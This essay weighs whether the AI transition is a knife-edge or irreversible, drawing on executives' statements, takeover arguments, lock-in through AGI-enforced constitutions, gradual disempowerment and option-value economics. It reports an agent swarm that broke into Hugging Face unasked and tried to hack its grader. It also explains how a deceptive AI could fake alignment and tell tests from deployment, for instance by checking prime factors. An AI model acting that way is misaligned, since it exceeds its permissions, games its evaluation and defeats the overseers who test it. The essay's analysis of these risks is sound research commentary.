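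The statements became more anxious in the autumn. In September, Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else. NDTV's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly* reports that he wanted a "narrow middle path" between these outcomes. In November, Amodei wrote that AI development had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

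On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They understandably don't know where the threshold is, but the plan depends on someone finding it.

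A narrow path also differs from a razor's edge because it has a drop on both sides, so a society can overcorrect. A razor's edge has one good side, and a society that has moved far enough to that side is safe. If governments allowed only a few trusted companies to build powerful AI, they might find the technology easier to control, but one of those companies would be closer to dominating everyone else. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) opposes broad restrictions partly for this reason, and prefers narrow ones that address specific, measurable risks.

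All of these executives sell AI or want to. An executive who calls this a critical moment may well be sincere, but the claim also advertises how powerful the product is. Their statements are better evidence of what the industry believes than of where any threshold is.

### Whether outcomes are all or nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the bleakest case for extreme outcomes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until its behaviour scores well, but can't directly write its goals and don't know what it will pursue once it is far more capable. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have reason to take the resources that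 people live on and to stop anyone from interfering. They can't say how it would win, but they think the outcome is still predictable, just as someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that good outcomes depend on more than alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue what people want them to. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a small group that controlled superintelligence could seize power, that researchers could develop new weapons of mass destruction, and that AI could distort public debate instead of improving it. Governments would also have to decide what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. Safe superintelligence could help with some of these challenges, but some will arise before it exists. For example, agreements to share power may be possible only while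 nobody knows who will end up with it.

If there are many challenges, mixed results become likely. Suppose there are six independent challenges, each with an 80% chance of going well. The chance that all six go well is 26%, and the chance that all six go badly is less than 0.01%. In the other 74% of cases, some go well and some go badly. If everything depended on a single challenge, there would be no mixed results.

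Whether mixed results lead to a middling future depends on how the challenges combine. If each failure halves the value of the future, the most likely mixed results are one or two failures, which have a combined chance of 64% and leave people with a half or a quarter of what they could have had. If any single failure is fatal, there are again only two outcomes, and the bad one has a 74% chance. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be fatal in this sense, but an unfair division of the asteroids probably wouldn't be.

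The order of the challenges also matters. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI takeover comes early and leaves nobody to face the others. This supports only half of the all-or-nothing view. Extinction has no degrees, but futures in which people survive could range from wonderful to miserable. These futures are also hard to rank. Windows on Theory doesn't count a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group as good, even if everyone is materially well off, but someone who cares mainly about ending poverty might be fairly happy with it.

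### How close the threshold is

Yudkowsky and Soares believe outcomes will be extreme and irreversible, but not that they rest on a razor's edge. They think practically any attempt to build superintelligence with present methods would end in extinction, however careful the developers were. In the model's terms, humanity starts at 0.2, so they want an international ban rather than small improvements in safety work. *Keep The Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also predicts that the present course will lead to a superintelligence that people can't control.

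Amodei is far more hopeful. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones.

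Much of this dispute is about how much delay it would take to reach the threshold. Amodei's earlier claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk comes closest to a razor's edge, because it implies that a modest delay could make a large difference. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, so a one-year delay might achieve little by itself. Nobody has a measurement that would settle this, and the people who know the systems best disagree, which is a reason to distrust confident estimates.

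Yudkowsky and Soares add that people get only one try. Researchers can test a safety method on AI that is too weak to kill them, but the method has to work the first time on AI that could. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't repair after launch. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing a series of less powerful systems, so that people could learn from experience and avoid having "one shot to get it right". This works if stronger systems go wrong in the same ways as weaker ones, but much less well if a system can tell when people are testing it and behaves differently when they aren't.

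During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to Amodei, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading it. In September, he worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, two professors in Sydney quoted in The Week, saw the incident as a gross security failure at OpenAI, not a sign of emerging superintelligence.

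Both descriptions can be accurate. The agents did things that nobody wanted, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But people found out, the damage was small, and competitors could learn from it. A society with only one try usually wouldn't get a small failure to learn from first, though getting one doesn't guarantee that it will avoid a serious failure later.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes a much longer period of danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), he compares human history to a journey that has reached a narrow ledge along a cliff. He dates this stage from the first atomic test in 1945, when people began to acquire the power to destroy themselves without the wisdom to avoid doing so. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. That estimate included a one in ten chance of a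 catastrophe from AI that doesn't share human goals, and about a one in ten thousand chance of one from natural risks such as asteroids. Ord offers these figures as rough judgements.

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. Ord concludes that the dangerous period can't last very long, because people will either reduce the risk or succumb to it. But one in six per century, if it is spread evenly, is less than 0.2% a year. At that level of risk, a society can make many mistakes and recover. Ord gives good reasons to think this is an unusually dangerous period, but they don't show that the next few decisions will settle everything.

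### AI as a normal technology

Critics also question how fast the transition will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Inventing a new method, building a useful product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it are separate steps, each with its own speed limit.

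Factories gained little from electric motors for decades after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the motors. Hospitals have been cautious about AI with good reason. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, performed much worse in real wards than in its developer's tests and missed about two thirds of cases.

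If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies face a long series of ordinary decisions and can revise most of them. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect people to stay in control of AI and more and more jobs to involve supervising it. They also warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

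The thesis that AI is a normal technology is mainly about how technology spreads through society, and much less about how good the next model is. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, suggests that readers who came round to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, the rapid improvement in AI since then doesn't count heavily against the thesis.

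Their position has moved somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, so people also have to find ways to speed up testing. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers AI agents had produced.

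Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) similarly criticise visions in which AI dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress.

One objection to the original essay is that slow adoption protects people only from changes that need adoption. A cyberattack needs only one attacker, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need approval from an institution such as a hospital. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. This is a better objection than the one in *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, which suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

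Slow institutions also delay the response to danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that history would take the same course in less time if everything sped up tenfold, but people can't think, talk or learn ten times faster. In their thought experiment, the past century's technology arrives on schedule while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Another version of this thought experiment compresses the events themselves. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a different and much riskier decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the point with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello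 to another tree.

Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that hospitals, factories and most people's lives will change slowly, and Amodei may also be right that parliaments have little time to act before someone can do serious damage.

### Disruptions that became governable

History offers another reason for doubt. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that no past transition was a true singularity. Printing, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet all caused upheaval, and people eventually developed laws, norms and institutions to deal with them. Makrehchi calls these rapid but still governable changes phase transitions.

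Humanity as a whole can absorb a disruption that particular societies don't survive. Makrehchi lists the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, as a disruption that evolving states and markets absorbed. Most of those states were European. Conquest and smallpox destroyed the Aztec and Inca empires within decades, and by most estimates the large majority of the people in the Americas died within a century or so. The outcome for their societies was extreme and irreversible.

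The historical record also can't contain a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to write about it. This makes our survival so far weaker evidence about the risk than it seems. Near misses are more informative. Governments did learn to manage nuclear weapons, but they were also lucky. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believed that war had broken out and was ready to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another officer on board, talked him out of it.

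Makrehchi concedes that AI's worst risks may not follow the historical pattern and proposes several tests. It would be a bad sign if AI systems substantially improved themselves without human oversight, if harm grew faster than audits and incident reports could contain it, or if change overwhelmed schools, courts and labour markets within months. It would be a good sign if chips, energy and data still limited progress, and if simple trends still predicted how well new models perform.

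At the end of 2026 the results are mixed. Chips and electricity remain scarce, and people still direct AI research, though AI now speeds it up considerably. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against oversight. The test based on trends is the least useful, because a society can cross a threshold without a break in the trend. In the model, a drop in the careful share from 0.51 to 0.49 looks like an ordinary small decline, and the difference shows only years later.

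### What "no way back" means

Bostrom makes a similar point about the singularity. The Week reports that he compares it to falling into a black hole, where someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, but everything still looks the same to them. This may be true, but it is very hard to test, because if a point of no return is invisible, life going on as usual is no evidence either way.

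Altman's statements are easier to assess because he later supported changes of course. Fifteen months after he declared humanity past the event horizon, he backed a slower pace of AI development, and in November 2026 he proposed limits on superintelligence. These positions are consistent only if "past the event horizon" means that people can't uninvent AI, not that they can't slow or redirect it. Each way of changing course has its own point of no return. Withdrawing AI from the economy could become unrealistic many years before governments lose the power to slow the training of stronger systems.

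People could also give up control without any single moment of decision. The 2026 essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* considers a case in which people hand over decisions gradually and voluntarily until the change suddenly becomes permanent. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Brockman strongly oppose a gradual handover. Altman added that it would be very bad if AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

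Jedlička examines accounts of gradual decline in which every feedback makes the situation worse. He instead expects social reactions to make AI's path branch, turn back or change abruptly. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

A strong enough reaction could remove the edge. Suppose that in the earlier model accidents frighten voters and customers whenever too many developers are careless, while companies relax whenever nearly all of them are careful. If this reaction closes more than half of the gap to the midpoint each year, it outweighs the effect of copying. When the share of careful developers drifts to 0.45 or 0.55, it then returns towards 0.5. The midpoint is now stable, so about half the developers stay careful and the society reaches neither the good outcome nor the bad one.

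Many technologies have led to mixed outcomes, and AI may too. But voters and customers have to react quickly enough, and have enough power over developers to make them respond. If they lose that power, nothing pushes society back towards a mixed outcome, and it again faces an unstable threshold between good and bad ones.

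## Whether one transition could fix the far future

Most of the irreversible changes described so far would last for decades, centuries or, in the case of nuclear waste, perhaps 200,000 years. Some researchers think the transition to advanced AI could settle important features of civilisation for much longer. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They mainly claim that such institutions are technically feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build them.

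### What it means to settle the long run

Under this definition, a feature of the future is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Suppose this observer gives each of four forms of government a 25% chance of prevailing in the end, but after a world war gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. The war has then locked in that form of government, even if it takes another thousand years to arrive. A keyboard that takes over a market follows the same pattern on a far smaller scale.

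Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice*, that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change, is closer to ordinary usage. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid it because it requires specifying for whom change is impossible; for example, people designed to dislike a reform could carry it out but never would. They admit that their own definition has the drawback that it does not distinguish a ruler's rash decision from a conclusion that a society reached after centuries of careful thought.

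William MacAskill considers their definition of lock-in the best one, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) he prefers the term in the title. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, but the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change society at any time and don't. The line between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence is also blurry, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear for something to count as lock-in.

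MacAskill sets three conditions for persistent path-dependence: the effects could easily not have happened, they can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future is likely to be. The direction clock hands turn could easily have been different and may never change, but it fails the third condition because it makes nobody better or worse off.

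Many people who think about the distant future believe that only extinction meets all three conditions, and that the effects of everything else eventually fade. MacAskill thinks extinction is less special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances are 50%, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Even extinction would then mostly change which civilisation lives here, so anyone who wants to prevent it for the sake of the distant future already needs a view about which civilisations are better.

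### An AI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill, summarising *AGI and Lock-in*, imagines a government or alliance that dominates the world and wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that don't. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single accident can destroy them all. Because the AI systems that do the daily work have to keep learning, which might change their goals, the government regularly reloads the original AGI to check them.

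Checking against the original matters because small errors add up. A carpenter who measures each plank against the previous one may find the hundredth noticeably too long, even if no single error was visible. Measuring every plank against the first prevents this. A written constitution can't serve as the same kind of fixed reference for a society, because judges have to interpret it and the judges change. MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

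Computers can also keep the stored copies accurate. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. Keeping the data at several sites works similarly. If each site has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and lost sites are promptly rebuilt, three sites are all destroyed in the same year about once in a million years. With ten sites, the chance of losing them all in the same year at any point in a million years is about one in a hundred trillion.

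These numbers hold only if the copies fail independently. If an event that destroys every copy at once, such as a cyberattack, has a one in a million chance of happening each year, the institution has a 63% chance of losing everything within a million years, however many copies it keeps. Finnveden and colleagues accept that copying protects only against local accidents. They think an AI civilisation could survive most natural disasters, because asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power for a few years. They are less sure about cybersecurity.

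Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent, if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a country could also make an irrevocable commitment by itself, for example to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating hurt the country too. That might deter an attacker, but nobody could call off a retaliation that turned out to be a mistake.

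### Rulers and successors who never change

Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate a society. AI systems don't age, and advances in medicine might stop people from ageing too. MacAskill asks readers to imagine Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

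The historical evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality alone would probably do little to preserve a regime. It would do more for a regime that had already dealt with coups and invasions.

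Values could also outlast rulers who chose what their successors wanted. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody designs, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator could then rule without secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. The same technology could hold back a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents would end it by passing on their own views perfectly.

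People might even make their own beliefs unchangeable. A religious believer could choose to become unable to doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Some of these changes would last because the person would no longer want to reverse them. For example, someone could choose to want to obey a teacher and also to want to keep that desire.

### The end of outside disruption

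Regimes have often fallen because of events beyond their control. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. MacAskill gives several reasons why such shocks might stop. A world government would have no foreign enemies. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for floods and epidemics. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once a society reached technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have discovered every important technology.

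Even without a world government, borders could stop moving if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space, where the first owners of a star system might hold it indefinitely. The initial rules for allocating star systems would then matter a great deal, since "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so the allocation could come soon after AI speeds up technological progress.

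### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need any of these technologies at first. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone knows how to preserve a regime forever.

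A regime's chance of lasting into the far future depends heavily on the assumption that each period it must survive is twice as long as the one before. With a constant 95% chance of surviving each decade, a regime has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the periods instead start at a decade and double in length, seventeen of them cover more than a million years, and a 95% chance of surviving each one gives the regime a 42% chance of lasting that long. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, it also has to become safer with each period. If the 5% risk halves every time, the regime's chance of surviving all of them is about 90%.

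It is an open question whether a real regime could keep using each period in power to secure a longer one. It would have to improve its defences against dangers it hadn't yet met, over periods much longer than its own experience. Past rulers had the same incentive, and many tried to use ten years in power to secure twenty more, but none came close to extending their rule indefinitely.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how lock-in could begin with reasonable motives. If AGI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, people might need far more stable institutions just to live out their own lifetimes. Once they had built those institutions, making them last a few more centuries might take little extra effort. A society could also begin by preventing catastrophes and decide only later which values to preserve, so there might be no identifiable moment when it locked them in.

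### How much this century might settle

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, and he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

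In a simple case, the future will be either good or bad, with an even chance of each. If the events of this century settled the matter completely, the variance in the outcome would fall to zero. It would fall by a third if, by 2100, a well-informed observer put the chance of a good future at either 79% or 21%. That would be an extraordinary amount for one century to decide, but the less likely outcome would still happen about one time in five.

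The estimate depends heavily on when AGI arrives. MacAskill cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the same argument, he gives more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress, will begin within ten years.

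### Constant change and the roulette wheel

The obvious objection to the idea that one transition could fix the far future is that nothing in history has lasted that way. Empires, religions and moral codes have changed constantly, including many that claimed to be eternal. MacAskill replies that unpredictable change can still end in a lasting state, just as a roulette ball always settles in one slot. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical discussion of the book, considers it contentious that societies are flexible early on and rigid later.

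MacAskill's roulette analogy shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change. A roulette ball stops because friction slows it down, so MacAskill needs to show that something similar is slowing historical change. His list of mechanisms is meant to do this, and it deserves more weight than the analogy. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that even a small yearly chance of entering an absorbing state, one that society can't leave, adds up over time, so society will probably stabilise some of its features eventually. But their argument doesn't show that this will happen in the next hundred years, and it assumes that permanent states exist, which is the point in dispute.

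### Rivals, drift and disloyal machines

The economist Robin Hanson (2022) disputes the link between immortality and stable values in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He points out that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep altering it and it works less well as it ages. Immortality doesn't produce a single ruler, since immortal beings could compete indefinitely. Hanson is also sceptical that one AI could improve fast enough to take over the world.

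An old program usually stops working because the systems around it have changed, though the file itself may be intact. This answers part of the objection, because a government could reload its original AGI exactly as it was, while a firm cannot restore its founder. But before it could judge anything, the reloaded AGI would have to learn about a world it had never seen, and that learning might change its goals.

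Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards against drift. The institution could wake many copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument reliably changed the copies' minds, the institution could ban it, and a very cautious institution could stop all research in philosophy or even technology. Stagnation would make it much easier to keep a society stable on Earth for a million years. But a society that never learned to leave Earth would probably die out within one or two billion years, when the planet could no longer support complex life. Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every source of drift.

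A more serious difficulty for their argument is that they mostly assume power is not divided. They ask what an institution could do if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to create it and let it defend itself. Such an institution could afford to watch everyone. They estimated in 2022 that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses would cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI watcher of that size assigned to one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If computing prices fell tenfold each decade, it would cost less than $900 after twenty years. But if several powers with different values survived, and defence was not much easier than attack, those better at growing or fighting would tend to gain ground, and the future would depend partly on that competition.

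The method also requires an AGI that really has the goal its makers intended. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a capable AI system, trained under the threat that developers will alter its weights, would treat a constitution as an outside constraint and pretend to hold its values while looking for ways around them. This is a prediction about future systems, but tests could miss such deception. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number. Finding those factors may be beyond the testers, but the AI could check them by multiplying, and then conclude that it was no longer in a test. Finnveden and his co-authors hope that developers will learn to read an AI system's goals directly from its internal workings.

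They expect that if people kept building more capable AI without learning to align it, misaligned systems would end up in charge and ordinary politics would not return. Those systems might be just as hard to remove as a regime that had aligned its AI successfully.

Some people would welcome a degree of permanence. A lasting ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, or a guarantee of basic rights, would also be a form of lock-in, and MacAskill has argued that people may need to make some institutions permanent to stop anyone from locking in worse values. Hanson considers this dangerous, because an authority strong enough to limit competition between values could also impose its own. MacAskill shares some of that caution, and in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin he argued against aiming for a specific utopia, since making today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors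 that nobody can see yet.

### Losing control without a decisive event

All these scenarios involve somebody who wants to control the future. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose the ability to correct course even if nobody wanted that and AI improved only gradually. In their view, governments, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people to work, fight, buy and vote. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests.

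A government that depends on taxing wages has a financial reason to respond to strikes. If wage taxes provide 80% of its revenue, a strike that halves wages costs it 40% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and wage taxes provide only 5%, the same strike costs it 2.5%. The government can then ignore the strikers, even though they still have the legal right to strike.

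Kulveit and his co-authors think that people who lose power in one area would also lose it in others. People with less economic power would have less political influence. A government that no longer needed their support could use AI to shape what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. They argue that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because the developer may be a company under pressure from its competitors. They think the resulting loss of control would be global and permanent, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

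*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests one reason the loss could be permanent. Institutions that respond only to visible crises lose the experts who plan for distant ones. Once human capacity has fallen below a threshold, the institutions don't rebuild it, because the money could go to more efficient AI systems instead. This would be hysteresis, since a government that had drifted into dependence would need a deliberate and expensive effort to get out.

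Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. When wages disappear, the owners of capital will still receive income, and they can have AI invest it. People with money will also decide which films and news services succeed, even if AI makes all of them. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing, particularly if they had truthful AI advisers. He guesses that a world with aligned AI in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

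Owning capital may protect people less than this suggests. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension has nothing to fall back on. If nearly everyone lived on dividends or state payments, they would depend entirely on governments continuing to respect their claims. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has no say in how the government spends it. But the monarchy lost its power through open conflict. Charles I fought a civil war over his powers and was executed in 1649, and James II was deposed in 1688. Powerful people seldom give up control without a fight, which supports Davidson's argument.

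Davidson also describes the most plausible version of the scenario he can think of, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, firms gain an advantage by using AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People come to believe it is fine for AI to pursue its own projects, and choose products that play down the risks. Those who object use less AI, so they grow poorer and less influential.

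Even if a few dozen people remained in control, everyone else would have lost the ability to correct society's course, so the control of those few matters less here than Davidson implies. His argument that a slow process leaves time to respond is more reassuring, since people could watch the problem develop and use AI to help solve it. But they would have to act while governments and employers still needed them.

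Jedlička expects AI to provoke resistance. He points to the English Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, but concedes that the direct effects of both were often short-lived. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better at organising. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios couldn't yet make films without them, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose this kind of leverage.

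Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be global. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party controls both the economy and public debate, so AI may spread through these societies at different speeds and with different results. A country that kept people in charge could show others that this was possible, but it would have to withstand economic and military competition from countries that had handed over more to AI.

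## The value of waiting before a choice that cannot be undone

A country that hands most of its work to AI may be unable to take it back, so it has good reason to find out beforehand what would happen. Waiting is one way to find out, but it has drawbacks, and the country may learn nothing from it. Economists have worked out the value of this knowledge, but they disagree about whether a society can get it without using the technology.

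### Quasi-option value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to adopt a technology that it could never withdraw. Adoption brings an immediate benefit of 10. Later, the technology has a 60% chance of turning out well and bringing another 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly and causing a loss of 120. The government will learn which in a year, whether or not it has adopted the technology.

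Adopting now is worth 22: 10 in the first year, plus a later result worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average. Committing today to adopt next year, whatever the news, is worth only 12, because the government misses the first year's 10. If it waits for the news and adopts only if the technology is good, it has a 60% chance of getting 100 and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth 60 on average.

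Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with the news minus the value of waiting without it, here 60 − 12 = 48. It equals 0.4 × 120, the average loss that the news lets the government avoid. In general, if *B* is the uncertain later payoff, the quasi-option value is the average of max(*B*, 0) minus the larger of zero and the average of *B*. It can't be negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns.

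In this example, the government should adopt now only if the immediate benefit is more than 48. If the benefit were 50 instead of 10, adopting now would be worth 62, while waiting would still be worth 60. A positive quasi-option value is therefore a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by objecting that economists who studied pollution damage had treated an uncertain matter as certain. In the example, that would mean replacing the gamble with its average of 12 and adopting at once. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result independently in the same year. Neither argument depends on a dislike of risk, since the government in the example cares only about averages and still does better by waiting.

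Investors use a slightly different measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized. It compares waiting with adopting now, which here gives 60 − 22 = 38. This equals the quasi-option value minus the 10 that waiting costs. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the two measures. People who quote an "option value" without saying which one they mean can easily count the cost of waiting twice, or not at all.

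### What the result depends on

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it brings is unreliable. Suppose a year of tests would never reject a good technology but would catch only half of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 60 − 0.2 × 120 = 36, still well above 22. It is the better choice as long as the tests would catch at least 21% of bad technologies.

Waiting can be better even when the choice can be undone, if undoing it is expensive enough. Suppose the government could withdraw a bad technology before it did its damage, at a cost of *c*. Adopting now would then be worth 10 + 60 − 0.4*c*, which is more than the 60 from waiting if *c* is below 25. If *c* is above 25, the government should wait.

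Competition can make waiting the worse choice for a company. If a rival might take the whole opportunity during the year, waiting is worth 60 only if that doesn't happen, and adopting now is better once the chance of losing the opportunity is above 63%. Adopting now would then be sensible for the company, but for the rest of society it means that somebody adopts the technology before anyone has the news.

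Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. Their result doesn't always hold when a government can build part of a project, such as half a dam, and the benefits aren't proportional to its size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who strongly dislike having more in some years and less in others. If such people expect to be better informed and richer later, they may consume more now, which can mean more irreversible investment.

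The most important assumption for AI is that the news arrives whatever the government does. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, notes that human activity can affect the flow of information, but leaves that complication for later work. If adopting the technology were the only way to learn whether it was good, the government could wait for ever and still be choosing between 22 and 12. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting has no benefit if it can't resolve people's ignorance.

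### Learning as time passes

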